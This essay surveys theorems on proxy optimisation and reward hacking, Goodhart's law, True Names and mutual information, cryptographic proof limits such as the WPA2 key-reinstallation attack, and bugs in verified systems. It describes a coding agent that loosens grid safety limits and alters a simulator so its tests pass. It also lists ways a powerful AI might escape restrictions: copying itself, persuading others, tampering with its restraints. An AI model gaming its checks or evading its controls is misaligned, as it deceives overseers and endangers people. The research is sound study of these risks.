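Their example is a website that recommends content and has four features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers' proxy includes only revenue and engagement. As the system maximises the proxy, true utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls. Suppose the proxy is the sum of its two features and no feature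 can go below zero. True utility is highest when each feature is 5, which makes it 20. The proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are about 7.07 each and the other two features are zero, which makes true utility about 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its lower bound there. Suppose the system has settled while diversity, which the proxy omits, is still above its lower bound. Reducing diversity slightly would free some of the budget without changing the proxy. Using the freed budget to increase revenue would then raise the proxy, so the settled state did not maximise it. The argument relies on the features sharing a budget. If diverse content used none of the budget, the system would gain nothing by cutting it.

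The theorem does not show that the final state is bad. *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), by the philosopher Sven Neth, gives a harmless case with two features x and y, a cost limit of x + y ≤ 5, true utility x + 2y and proxy y. Here y adds twice as much utility as x for the same cost, so maximising the proxy, which cuts x to its minimum, also maximises true utility. Any argument against maximising a proxy therefore also needs the premise that states with the omitted features at their minimum are bad.

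### When the final state is a loss

Neth's main example also has two features, which might be happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y, but beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. The feasible states are those with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, where x and y are both at least zero. Each further unit of a feature uses up twice as much of the limit of 20 as the one before.

The true optimum splits the budget equally, so 2^x = 10 and both features are about 3.32, for a true utility of 6.64. To maximise the proxy, the system cuts y to 0. This leaves 19 for x, so x is about 4.25, and true utility is also 4.25. One route to that state from (3, 3) looks like this:

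| State (x, y) | Cost | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 16 | 3 | 6 |
| (3.58, 3) | 20 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| (4, 2) | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| (4.25, 0) | 20 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

At first the system uses the unused part of the budget, and true utility rises with the proxy. After that it can raise x only by lowering y, and each further unit of x requires giving up more y, until the last 0.25 units of x require giving up 2 units of y. Someone who starts from (3, 3) ends up 1.75 worse off, but someone who starts from (2, 2), where true utility is 4, ends up 0.25 better off.

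A second theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, about when the final state is bad, uses a condition that Neth calls Compactness. The condition is that, for every level of utility, the states within the cost limit that have at least that much true utility form a closed and bounded set, ignoring the features' lower bounds. Such a set includes its own edges and does not stretch to infinity. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction either exceeds the cost limit or takes true utility below the chosen level. They prove that Compactness holds exactly when maximising any incomplete proxy can push true utility below any level, provided that an omitted feature has a low enough lower bound.

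Neth's example satisfies Compactness. The feature x cannot exceed 4.32, because 2^x has to stay below 20, but y can fall to its lower bound. If that bound were −10 instead of 0, the proxy's maximum would have a true utility of about −5.7.

Neth argues that Compactness is too weak. It holds in his example whatever the starting state, yet someone who starts from (2, 2) gains, because the lower bound on y prevents the loss. The theorem predicts harm only if that bound is low enough, and in a real case it might not be.

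He also argues that Compactness is too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. For example, 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)) ranks all states in the same order as x + y but never falls below 0. Every feasible state then has a utility of at least 0, and without lower bounds the feasible states stretch to infinity, so Compactness fails. The system still moves from (3, 3) to the worse state (4.25, 0) under either function, so a condition for harm should not depend on which one we use.

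Neth offers two conditions instead. Minimal Balance holds if every feasible state that maximises true utility has at least one omitted feature above its lower bound. The state that maximises the proxy has every omitted feature at its lower bound, so under this condition it cannot also maximise true utility. The condition holds in his example from any starting point, including (2, 2), so it does not imply that anyone ends up worse off than before.

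Actual Balance is a stronger condition. It holds if some omitted feature is above its lower bound now and every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the present one. It holds from (3, 3), since no state with y = 0 is worth more than 4.25, but fails from (2, 2), which is worth only 4. When Actual Balance holds, maximising the proxy eventually makes things worse than at the start. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. Publishing slightly less significant papers might be worthwhile if the department could publish more of them, but no number of minimally significant papers would be as good as what it has now.

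Actual Balance fits the example better than Compactness does, but it comes close to assuming the conclusion. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem shows what state the system ends up in, and Actual Balance is the assumption that such states are worse than the present one, so anyone who doubts the conclusion will also doubt the condition. Still, people can sometimes judge that the condition holds without a formula for true utility. For example, they can tell that a world with the minimum of breathable air would be worse than this one.

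Both theorems concern where the system ends up and don't indicate how long it takes to get there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two changes to the procedure avoid the loss. In one, the system keeps every omitted feature at its present value, so any gain in a suitable proxy is an equal gain in true utility. For example, starting from (3, 3) with y fixed at 3, the system stops at (3.58, 3). This is difficult because the system must hold every omitted feature fixed, including those nobody has thought to list.

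The other change is to keep replacing the proxy. At each stage, the proxy contains the feature on which extra resources would add most to true utility and the one on which they would add least, while the other features stay fixed. Under Compactness and some smoothness assumptions, this process reaches the true optimum. Neth objects that a designer could choose those two features only by measuring how much every feature contributes to true utility, and people use proxies because they cannot measure that.

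### A proxy that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), ask for the stronger guarantee that improving on the proxy, at any stage of training, never means doing worse on the true objective. Their setting is reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions, perhaps at random, and a reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if some policy scores higher than another on one function but lower on the other, and unhackable otherwise. Ties do not count as disagreements.

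They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. If the proxy gives a point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, the robot prefers cleaning only the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and bedroom is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen. It may score two sets of rooms equally when the owner prefers one of them, but it never gives a higher score to the set the owner likes less.

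This holds only if, for each room, the robot either always cleans it or never does. If the robot can also act at random, the proxy becomes hackable. For example, a policy that always cleans the attic and nothing else scores 1 on the proxy and 1 for the owner. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time scores only 0.9 on the proxy but 1.9 for the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same score or both rank all policies in the same order. A proxy that is useful but simpler than the true reward is therefore hackable. The theorem covers any environment with finitely many states and actions.

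The proof depends on visit counts. A policy's visit count for a state and an action is the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits usually counting for less. The policy's expected total reward is the sum of each visit count multiplied by the corresponding reward, so it is linear in the visit counts. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of visit counts in which expected reward rises fastest.

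Policies with the same proxy score lie on a flat slice through this space, at right angles to the proxy's direction. The true reward varies within the slice unless it is constant or points in the proxy's direction or the opposite one. If it varies, we can start from a policy away from the edges and move within the slice to raise the true reward. Tilting that move very slightly lowers the proxy while the true reward still rises, so the pair is hackable. The pair is also hackable if the two rewards point in opposite directions, because any change that raises one lowers the other. A pair is therefore unhackable only if one of the rewards is constant or both rank policies identically.

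Random policies matter because they fill a solid region of the space, so there is always room for a small move of this kind. Policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy also fill a solid region, so restricting attention to them does not help. Policies in a finite list have gaps between them, and Skalse and colleagues prove that if at least two policies in such a list have different visit counts, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

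They describe their definition as "arguably too strict". It treats both directions of disagreement alike, although a policy that scores badly on the proxy and well on the true reward is rarely dangerous. A robot learning to wash dishes, for example, is unlikely to discover a solution to climate change. Their theorem shows that almost any proxy disagrees with the true reward about some pair of policies, but it doesn't show that training will find such a pair or that the disagreement will be large.

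### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses visit counts to explain a common form of the law, in which maximising a proxy helps at first and later does harm. The possible visit counts form a flat-sided solid whose corners correspond to policies that involve no randomness. Maximising a reward means moving as far as possible across this solid in the reward's direction.

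Suppose the proxy and the true reward point in different directions, less than 90° apart. A system that starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction raises both rewards until it reaches a face. It then has to turn and move along the face in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest, which may lower the true reward. The path can turn again at each new face, and every turn takes it further from the proxy's direction. This explains why harm becomes more likely as optimisation continues, and less likely if the angle between the rewards is small.

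The route from (3, 3) in Neth's example has the same shape, but with a curved edge instead of flat faces. The proxy increases fastest along the x-axis, and true utility increases fastest along the diagonal, 45° away. Both rise until the system reaches the cost limit at (3.58, 3). There the path turns downwards by about 56°, and true utility begins to fall.

Karwowski and colleagues use this geometry to decide when to stop. Suppose a designer believes that the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy. Once the path has turned by an angle φ from the proxy's direction, it could be lowering the true reward if φ + θ exceeds 90°. The designer can't observe the true reward but can work out φ from the proxy, which rises per unit of distance at its maximum rate multiplied by cos φ. The rule is therefore to stop when this rate falls below the maximum rate multiplied by sin θ. For θ = 30°, the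 threshold is half the maximum rate.

Applied to Neth's example with θ = 45°, the rule stops the system when it reaches the cost limit. From (3, 3) the system ends at (3.58, 3) with a true utility of 6.58, and from (2, 2) it ends at (4, 2) with a true utility of 6. Both are well above the 4.25 it would get by continuing. But the rule can stop the system too early, because it acts as soon as any reward within θ might fall. If true utility had been x, stopping at (3.58, 3) would have missed a gain of about 0.7.

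Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, with randomly generated pairs of rewards. Without the rule, the true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of their experiments. The rule prevented all of these falls, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. People don't write objectives at random, so the 19.3% does not estimate how often such falls would happen with objectives that people write.

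The guarantee fails if θ is too small, and designers could easily underestimate θ. They can compare a proxy with expert judgements, but mostly on behaviour that has already occurred. Two rewards may agree closely on that behaviour and still point in very different directions, because they disagree about behaviour nobody has tried.

### When the proxy is nearly right everywhere

A simple argument bounds the harm from maximising a proxy. Suppose the proxy P and true utility U differ by at most ε in every state. Let p be a state that maximises P and u a state that maximises U.

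1. U(p) ≥ P(p) − ε, because the two differ by at most ε at p.
2. P(p) ≥ P(u), because p maximises the proxy.
3. P(u) ≥ U(u) − ε, because the two differ by at most ε at u.

Together these give U(p) ≥ U(u) − 2ε, so maximising the proxy loses at most 2ε compared with the best possible state. This holds however powerful the search is. If the best state has a true utility of 10 and ε is 1, the system ends up with at least 8.

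By the same steps, the loss is at most the amount by which the proxy underestimates the best state plus the amount by which it overestimates the chosen one. Errors in all other states do not add to the loss. But the maximiser tends to choose states that the proxy overestimates, so even a rare error can determine the result.

Small errors can also add up over a long task. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) gives a version of the bound for policies that collect a reward at each of H steps. Moving to a policy with a higher proxy score improves the true total by at least the gain in the proxy minus 2H times the largest error in any single reward. With errors of up to 0.01 and 1,000 steps, the amount subtracted is 20, so the true total could fall by as much as 5 when the proxy rises by 15.

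The 2ε bound is consistent with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem that the loss can be unlimited, as Neth's example shows. True utility differs from the proxy by y, which ranges from 0 to 4.25. Adding a constant of 2.12 to the proxy reduces the largest difference to about 2.12 and does not change which state maximises the proxy. The 2ε bound then allows a loss of 4.25, and the actual loss compared with the true optimum is about 2.4. If the lower bound on y is −10 instead, the best constant gives a 2ε bound of about 14.2, and the actual loss is about 12.3. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get an unlimited loss by letting the lower bound on y fall without limit, so the error is unlimited too.

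A proxy that is slightly wrong everywhere is therefore fairly safe, and the danger lies in states where the proxy is far off. The bound doesn't help with a definition that only accepts or rejects cases, such as the definition of a human as a "featherless biped", which was right about almost everything in Athens but wrongly included a plucked fowl. If acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as 0, any mismatch is an error of 1, and the bound is worthless because it guarantees a loss of at most 2 when the largest possible loss is 1.

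An error can have no upper limit and still rarely be large. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats the difference between a goal and its proxy as a random error, and studies what happens as the proxy score increases. It proves that the result depends on how common extreme errors are. If the goal and the error are independent and both follow a bell curve, a very high score usually comes from a high goal together with a high error, so selecting for the score still improves the goal. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve, and the goal is not, a very high score nearly always comes from a huge error, so the score reveals almost nothing about the goal and selecting for it is useless.

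Selection becomes harmful if large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, as when the most misleading articles get the most clicks. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal and give an example in which the goal falls to its minimum as the proxy score rises. In their example, lighter tails make the goal fall faster, because an extreme error then goes with an even lower goal, whereas *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes heavier tails as moving optimisation from useless to harmful. The effect of selection therefore depends on where large errors occur as well as how often.

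### How much a designer would have to specify

A designer might try to remove rare, large errors by supplying more information about what people want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a lower bound on how much information this would take. The theorem concerns a fixed objective that scores outcomes rather than actions, and an agent that knows its environment and maximises the objective perfectly.

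Marklund and colleagues count a result as catastrophic if its value is below a threshold somewhere between the values of two outcomes. In the first, a robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. In the second, a superintelligent robot maximises an arbitrary function of its camera images and might rearrange the world to produce images that score highly.

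In the simplest version, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and an outcome picked at random is safe with a small probability q. Each outcome is attainable with probability a, and the designer doesn't know which ones will be attainable when writing the objective. Naming one safe outcome is not enough, because the agent probably cannot bring it about and will turn to the next outcome on its list. The objective needs about 1/a safe outcomes at the top of the list before the agent can expect to reach one. If the result has to be safe with probability v, which is greater than q, the objective must contain at least

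(1/a) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

bits of information about what the designer wants. The part in square brackets measures how hard it is to pick out safe outcomes.

How alarming this is depends on the size of the bound. If v is 99%, q is one in a thousand and a is one in a million, the bound is just under 10 million bits, or a little over a megabyte, which any designer could supply. Marklund and colleagues have much larger quantities in mind, because they consider a coding agent whose outcome is the entire future record of prompts, data and logs. Specifying one such record might take terabytes, and they suggest that the agent might need millions or billions of them.

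The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is safe reveals nothing about any other. In reality, two records that differ by one character in a log are almost always equally good. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value, and only the groups are independent. The bound then depends on how likely it is that the agent can reach a given group. They argue that this probability may be just as tiny, but their argument depends heavily on the assumption that all the outcomes in a group are attainable or unattainable together. If one group contained every future in which the software kept working, an agent could almost always reach it, and the factor of millions or billions would disappear.

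Their example of a coding agent for an electricity grid shows why broad groups may be hard to describe. The agent's objective rewards fewer outages and good results in simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and then alters the simulator so the tests still pass. A designer could prohibit both actions after seeing them but could not list every such action in advance.

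Marklund and colleagues also prove that a weak objective can be useful when optimisation is limited. However few bits of information the designer supplies, some proxy, optimised with the right amount of pressure, does better than the best policies chosen without any information, provided that some of those policies can turn out better than others. They limit the pressure by penalising departures from those policies. The theorem guarantees that a suitable level of pressure exists but doesn't identify it.

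### What simple models leave out

In all these models, the modeller has already chosen the features, states or outcomes, and the true utility is a function of them. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask whether such models could ever settle the most serious version of the question, which they call extinction-level Goodhart's law. This is the hypothesis that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true or whether such extreme optimisation is achievable.

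They compare the problem to a dispute about a rocket. Bob says that it will miss the Moon because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model for testing his argument can be inaccurate in many ways, but it has to let the Moon move. In the same way, they set out an argument for extinction-level Goodhart's law and identify what a model must contain to test each step:

- People cannot specify their values perfectly, because concepts such as "human" and "happy" are hard to express in terms of physics. A model must therefore not treat such concepts as basic. If an agent has two actions labelled "help" and "harm", the model has removed the difficulty.
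- An agent with a faulty goal has reason to take things apart for resources, so the model must let it modify or dismantle almost anything.
- Taken far enough, this would kill people, so the model must have outcomes that represent extinction.
- A powerful agent could get around restrictions. The model must therefore allow at least one way of doing so, such as persuading other agents to help, copying itself, tampering with the mechanism that restricts it, or exploiting something its designers did not know about.

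Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model does not meet the first condition, because community well-being is one of the numbers in the list. The model can show what happens to well-being when a proxy omits it, but not when designers include it and define it badly. In Skalse and colleagues' theorem, the reward function is outside the environment, so an agent cannot tamper with it unless the modeller includes that possibility among the states.

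Each condition makes a model more complicated. To prove a theorem about extreme optimisation, mathematicians must also work out which strategies are nearly optimal for a given goal. They can do this for some versions of poker, but not for a world that contains people, governments and undiscovered physics. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that a model detailed enough to test the argument may be too complicated for proofs. Experiments might require building the systems whose safety is in question. The researchers leave open the possibility of dividing the argument into parts and studying each in a simpler model.

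## Definitions that are claimed to withstand unlimited search

The theorems about proxies concern objectives that leave something out or get something wrong. John Wentworth, who works on the mathematical foundations of AI alignment, thinks some formulas do neither. In *Why Agent Foundations?* he calls such a formula the True Name of a concept, meaning a mathematical formulation robust enough to withstand a lot of optimisation pressure. He thinks many people assume that every formal objective is an imperfect proxy because few have seen anyone find a True Name.

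Wentworth's example is a secure electronic device that gives off a radio signal. The designers want the signal to reveal nothing about the data inside, so they make its correlation with the data zero. An adversary later recovers some of the data using more complicated statistics. Wentworth argues that if the designers had made the mutual information zero instead, no amount of effort would have helped the adversary.

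### Correlation and mutual information

Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Suppose that the secret X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that the device leaks Y = X². Y is 1 both when X is −1 and when X is 1, so Y has no overall tendency to rise or fall as X rises, and the correlation is exactly zero. But anyone who sees Y learns whether X is 0.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The Scholarpedia article *Mutual information* gives the formula I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing Y.

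- Before seeing Y, there are three equally likely values, so H(X) = log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits.
- Y is 0 a third of the time, which leaves no uncertainty. It is 1 two-thirds of the time, which leaves two equally likely values, or 1 bit. The average is about 0.667 bits.
- The mutual information is therefore 1.585 − 0.667, or about 0.92 bits.

In *What's So Bad About Ad-Hoc Mathematical Definitions?*, Wentworth tells an invented story about how engineers might choose between the two measures. Bell Telephone has to send secret military messages so that the visible data contains no information about them. The statistician Karl Pearson suggests using the square of the correlation, which is easy to calculate, treats both variables alike and is zero whenever there is no information, but the enemy still reads the messages. The engineers could patch the requirement by demanding that various functions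 of X and Y also be uncorrelated, but they would keep needing to add conditions. Claude Shannon then suggests mutual information, the average number of bits a sender saves in describing X if the receiver already knows Y.

Pearson's measure fails because zero correlation does not imply zero information, although the reverse holds. In the example with three values, a patch that also checked the correlation between X² and Y would have exposed the leak, since that correlation is 1. Requiring zero mutual information applies every possible patch of this kind at once, because mutual information is zero exactly when no function of X correlates with any function of Y. The probabilities of the values of X are then the same whatever Y turns out to be, so an adversary who sees Y can guess X no better than someone who never saw it, however clever the adversary is and whatever they calculate from Y.

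Wentworth considers a definition ad hoc unless the intuitive arguments for it single out one formula, as enough equations single out one solution. Many formulas share the properties used to justify Pearson's. He also wants mathematical and empirical evidence that whatever satisfies the formula has the other properties people expect of the concept. The agreement between definitions of computability is similar evidence.

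Scott Garrabrant, another researcher on the foundations of agency, mostly agreed in a comment on *Why Agent Foundations?*, but objected to describing True Names by their robustness. He thinks robustness follows from a good formulation but isn't what makes it good, just as "it is robust to people trying to push it" is a poor account of inertia. Wentworth accepted this, though he thought robustness might still be a sufficient condition. The distinction matters because a definition that has survived every attack so far may only have faced weak ones, whereas the argument about zero mutual information explains why attacks on Y must fail.

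### Objections to the example

A reader called TLW objected that nobody can confirm zero mutual information from a finite sample. For example, two fair, independent coins have zero mutual information, but if both land heads, heads, tails in three tosses, the mutual information calculated from those results is about 0.92 bits. TLW added that the true value is never exactly zero in a physical device.

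Wentworth replied that small errors do little harm if they are small everywhere, citing the 2ε bound. Similarly, a signal that leaks a millionth of a bit about a secret can raise an adversary's chance of correctly answering a yes-or-no question about the secret by at most about 0.06 percentage points. But a million such signals could together leak a whole bit.

He also argued that designers do not need a general method for measuring mutual information, just as programmers can avoid infinite loops without a general method for detecting them. TLW answered that programmers can read their programs, whereas people know a physical system only through samples of its behaviour. This seems right, and it limits what a proof can show. Another commenter explained that designers can overlook a channel, such as vibrations or magnetic coupling between two components, or a way of exploiting a channel they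 know about. A proof of zero mutual information rules out every way of exploiting a known channel but does not cover overlooked channels, although the commenter thought the concept could help designers look for them.

Another objection is that two signals can each reveal nothing about a key and together reveal all of it. For example, a device's power use might depend on a random bit, and its radio signal on the exclusive-or of that bit with a bit of the key, which is 0 if the two bits are the same and 1 if they differ.

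| Key bit | Random bit (power use) | Exclusive-or (radio signal) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

All four rows are equally likely. A radio signal of 1 occurs once with a key bit of 0 and once with a key bit of 1, so observing the radio signal alone doesn't help anyone work out the key bit. The same is true of the power use. Somebody who observes both can work out the key bit every time. The mutual information between the key bit and each signal alone is zero, but between the key bit and the pair of signals it is 1 bit.

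The formula gives the right answer when designers apply it to everything the adversary can observe, but it does not specify what that includes, so designers have to know this from elsewhere.

A third doubt is whether concepts such as human values have a True Name. *Fundamentally Fuzzy Concepts Can't Have Crisp Definitions* argues, with admittedly low confidence, that some do not. People may have first used "cooperation" for one practice and then stretched it to others that seemed similar, by a messy and partly random process. A formula would have to be complicated enough to reproduce the results of that process. Defining cooperation as "maximising joint welfare", for example, wrongly includes two people who never interact. If the definition also requires interaction, forcing a rich person to give money to the poor still counts as cooperation.

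One commenter replied that it is hard to prove that no crisp definition exists, and that people sometimes find surprisingly good ones. Another recommended looking for a crisp concept near the fuzzy one, as mathematicians did with "polyhedron". This is Carnap's explication again, and it suits mathematicians, who are free to accept a substitute. Having a powerful AI system pursue a substitute for human values is much riskier, because the system may seek out cases where the substitute differs from those values. Wentworth speaks of the True Name of human values only "insofar as such a thing exists", and suggests that a formula for something that points to those values might do instead.

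### How cryptographers define security

Cryptography is a harder test of Wentworth's claim than his own examples, because real adversaries attack systems that people have proved secure. Cryptographers cannot usually demand zero mutual information between a message and its encrypted form, the ciphertext. The one-time pad achieves this by combining each bit of the message with a fresh random bit, using exclusive-or, but Shannon proved that this level of secrecy needs a key as long as the message. Most systems use short keys, and an adversary with unlimited time could try them all. Their ciphertexts therefore contain information about the message that nobody could extract in practice. Most users need a requirement stronger than zero correlation but weaker than zero mutual information.

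Cryptographers instead require security against every efficient adversary. Efficient usually means that the adversary's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length. A standard definition uses a game:

1. A referee chooses a secret key at random.
2. The adversary asks for encryptions of any messages it likes, then names two messages of equal length.
3. The referee tosses a coin to choose one of the two, encrypts it and hands over the ciphertext.
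4. The adversary may ask for more encryptions, and then guesses which message the referee chose.

Random guessing wins half the time, and the scheme is secure if no efficient adversary wins noticeably more often. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) gives a version with explicit limits, in which the adversary succeeds if it takes time t, makes q queries and is right with probability at least ½ + ε.

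The game covers every kind of partial information. An adversary that could tell whether an encrypted message mentions Paris would win by naming one message that does and one that does not. The game also rules out any scheme that always encrypts the same message in the same way, because the adversary could ask for an encryption of one of its two messages and compare it with the ciphertext it has to identify. This fits the informal concept of secrecy, since a spy who notices that an embassy has sent the same message twice has learned something.

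Another definition requires that for every efficient attacker who sees the ciphertext, there is an efficient simulator that does not see it but can work out any fact about the message almost as well. The ciphertext therefore gives the attacker almost no help in learning about the message.

A scheme that passes the game also meets this definition. The simulator chooses its own key, encrypts a string of zeros as long as the message, and runs the attacker on the result. If the attacker did noticeably worse with the encrypted zeros than with the real ciphertext, an adversary could submit the real message and the zeros as its two messages and use that difference to win the game. Cryptographers have also proved the converse. As with computability, though, definitions that agree may omit the same thing. Both definitions let the attacker see ciphertexts but not, for example, how long a device took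 to produce them.

### Why a requirement about every adversary is better than a list

A requirement about every efficient adversary includes attacks that nobody has invented yet. A list of known attacks works like a set of software tests, and a scheme can pass all of them and still fail against a new attack. Goldreich (2006) argues in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* that the behaviour that harms a system is almost always of a type its designer did not expect.

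Cryptographers prove such a requirement by reduction. They suppose that some program wins the game and, without assuming anything about how it works, use it to build another program that solves a problem they believe to be infeasible, such as factoring very large numbers. If that problem really is infeasible, no winning program exists, however ingenious the attacker.

The requirement covers every way of playing the game, but the people who write the game decide what the adversary sees, what it may do and what counts as winning. An attack can succeed by using information or actions that the game leaves out, or by achieving something that the game doesn't count as winning.

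### A proved protocol that failed

WPA2 is a standard for protecting Wi-Fi networks. A laptop and a router start with a shared secret, usually derived from the password. In a four-message handshake, they exchange random numbers and derive a fresh key. When the third message arrives, the laptop installs the key, sets a packet counter to zero and sends a confirmation. For each packet it then sends, it uses the key and the counter to generate a string of bits, and combines that string with the packet by exclusive-or, much as in a one-time pad. The counter rises with every packet so that no string is used twice.

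In *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens note that researchers had proved that the new key stays secret and, separately, that the encryption is secure. They broke the protocol anyway. An attacker between the two devices blocks the laptop's confirmation of the router's third message, so the router sends that message again. The laptop then reinstalls the same key and resets the counter to zero, so it encrypts its next packets with strings it has already used. The exclusive-or of two packets encrypted with the same string equals the exclusive-or of the unencrypted packets, so anyone who knows the contents of one can read the other.

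Both theorems are still true, because the attacker never learns the key and the theorem about the encryption assumed that no counter value occurs twice with the same key. The proofs about the four messages did not establish that assumption, since they did not model how a key is installed. In effect, people had used "the key stays secret" as a formal substitute for "the traffic stays secret", and the attack exposed traffic while the key stayed secret.

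Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures, and the body responsible for the standard adopted slightly different ones. In 2018 the two researchers found new variants of the attacks that bypassed both. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, built the first model detailed enough to contain the attacks. The model includes key installation and lets the attacker exploit a repeated counter value. Without the countermeasures, their automated prover found the attacks. They also proved that, with certain later countermeasures, the keys stay secret and a much larger class of attacks fails too.

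Their model was also incomplete. *Small Leaks Sink Great Ships* (2026) extends it with a password-dependent identifier that the router sends in its first message, and allows for passwords that are easy to guess. *What a Mesh* (2026) analyses the authentication protocol of WPA3, the newer standard released in 2018, using one model of the communication and another of the devices. It reports vulnerabilities in the specification that nobody had recognised.

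### The dispute over "provable security"

The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have criticised claims of provable security since 2004. Their *Another look at "provable security"* (2007) argued that the theorem-proof method of mathematics often has limited relevance to the field. The *Journal of Cryptology* published it as a position paper because it was controversial, and an *Editor's Note* (2007) reported that some researchers thought it did not belong in the journal.

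In their later review, Koblitz and Menezes say they would rather call a security proof an "argument". People treat theorems as certain, and non-specialists do not expect to question a proof. Practitioners may therefore stop examining a protocol, or assume that its proven security holds outside the proof's idealised conditions.

One of their examples is Bluetooth. When two devices pair, each sends the other a point with two coordinates, x and y, and they use these points to calculate a shared key. Each device then displays a six-digit number, and the owner compares the two numbers to check that nobody has changed the points. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published a proof that the procedure was secure. Nine years later Eli Biham and Lior Neumann broke it by replacing each y with zero. The six-digit number depends only on the x-coordinates, so the owner sees nothing wrong, and a quarter of the time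 both devices end up with a key of zero. Lindell's proof had treated each point as a single object and included both coordinates in the check, so in his version the owner would almost certainly have noticed the change.

Another example is the security definition for the short tags that devices attach to messages to show that nobody has altered them. The usual definition does not let the adversary submit a tag for checking, and three cryptographers proved that allowing this would not help the adversary forge one. The theorem was correct, but it made tag-checking look safe to leave out of the model. A real device takes a measurable time to check a tag, and a practical attack uses those times. A designer whose model leaves out tag-checking would not think of this danger.

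Koblitz and Menezes do see uses for security proofs, because a proof rules out some categories of attack and testers can then concentrate on the others. They repeat a remark by Brian Snow, formerly of the US National Security Agency, that adversaries benefit too, because they know which attacks are not worth trying. Attacks on a proved system will therefore tend to be ones that the model leaves out. A good record against attacks inside the model is weak evidence that the model is complete.

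Goldreich replied that rigorous analysis is useful for studying normal behaviour and indispensable for behaviour that nobody expects. He thinks designers should define their goals and assumptions clearly and prove that the goals follow from the assumptions. Simple assumptions are easier to evaluate than an unproven claim that a complicated system is secure. Applying the theory still takes judgement, and a mistake in an analysis is a reason to be more careful, not to give up rigour.

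The later history of WPA2 supports him on this last point. Vanhoef and Piessens had defended their first countermeasures only informally, and those countermeasures failed. Cremers and colleagues needed a formal model to establish which of the later ones work. However, they knew to include key installation in the model only because somebody had already carried out the attack.

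## Failures reported in verified software and proof checkers

The attack on WPA2 used a step that the security proofs had left out. Faults in other verified software also tend to be in parts that the proofs don't cover. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that their developers had proved correct. These systems keep copies of the same data on several servers, so that users still get answers when one server crashes.

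### Three verified distributed systems

In each system, the proof covers the protocol, the set of rules that keeps the servers' copies consistent. These rules are notoriously hard to implement. A much smaller layer of unverified code, called the shim, connects the protocol to the network and the disk. The proof assumes that the shim behaves as the developers described.

Fonseca and colleagues read the code and the specifications, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others. They also ran the servers while a tool duplicated and reordered network packets and made disk operations fail. They spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols and found none, but they found 16 bugs elsewhere.

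| Location of the bug | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shim | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Nine of the eleven shim bugs could make a server crash or hang. Verdi's servers periodically saved a snapshot of their data, but they erased the old snapshot before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. Chapar's servers relied on the network never delivering a message twice. When a message did arrive twice, an old update could overwrite a newer one, and a user might see the reply to a message but not the message itself.

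One of the shim bugs involved code generated from verified source. When a Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function on the leading server ran out of memory while listing what the other server had missed. The function had been proved correct, but the proof did not cover memory use.

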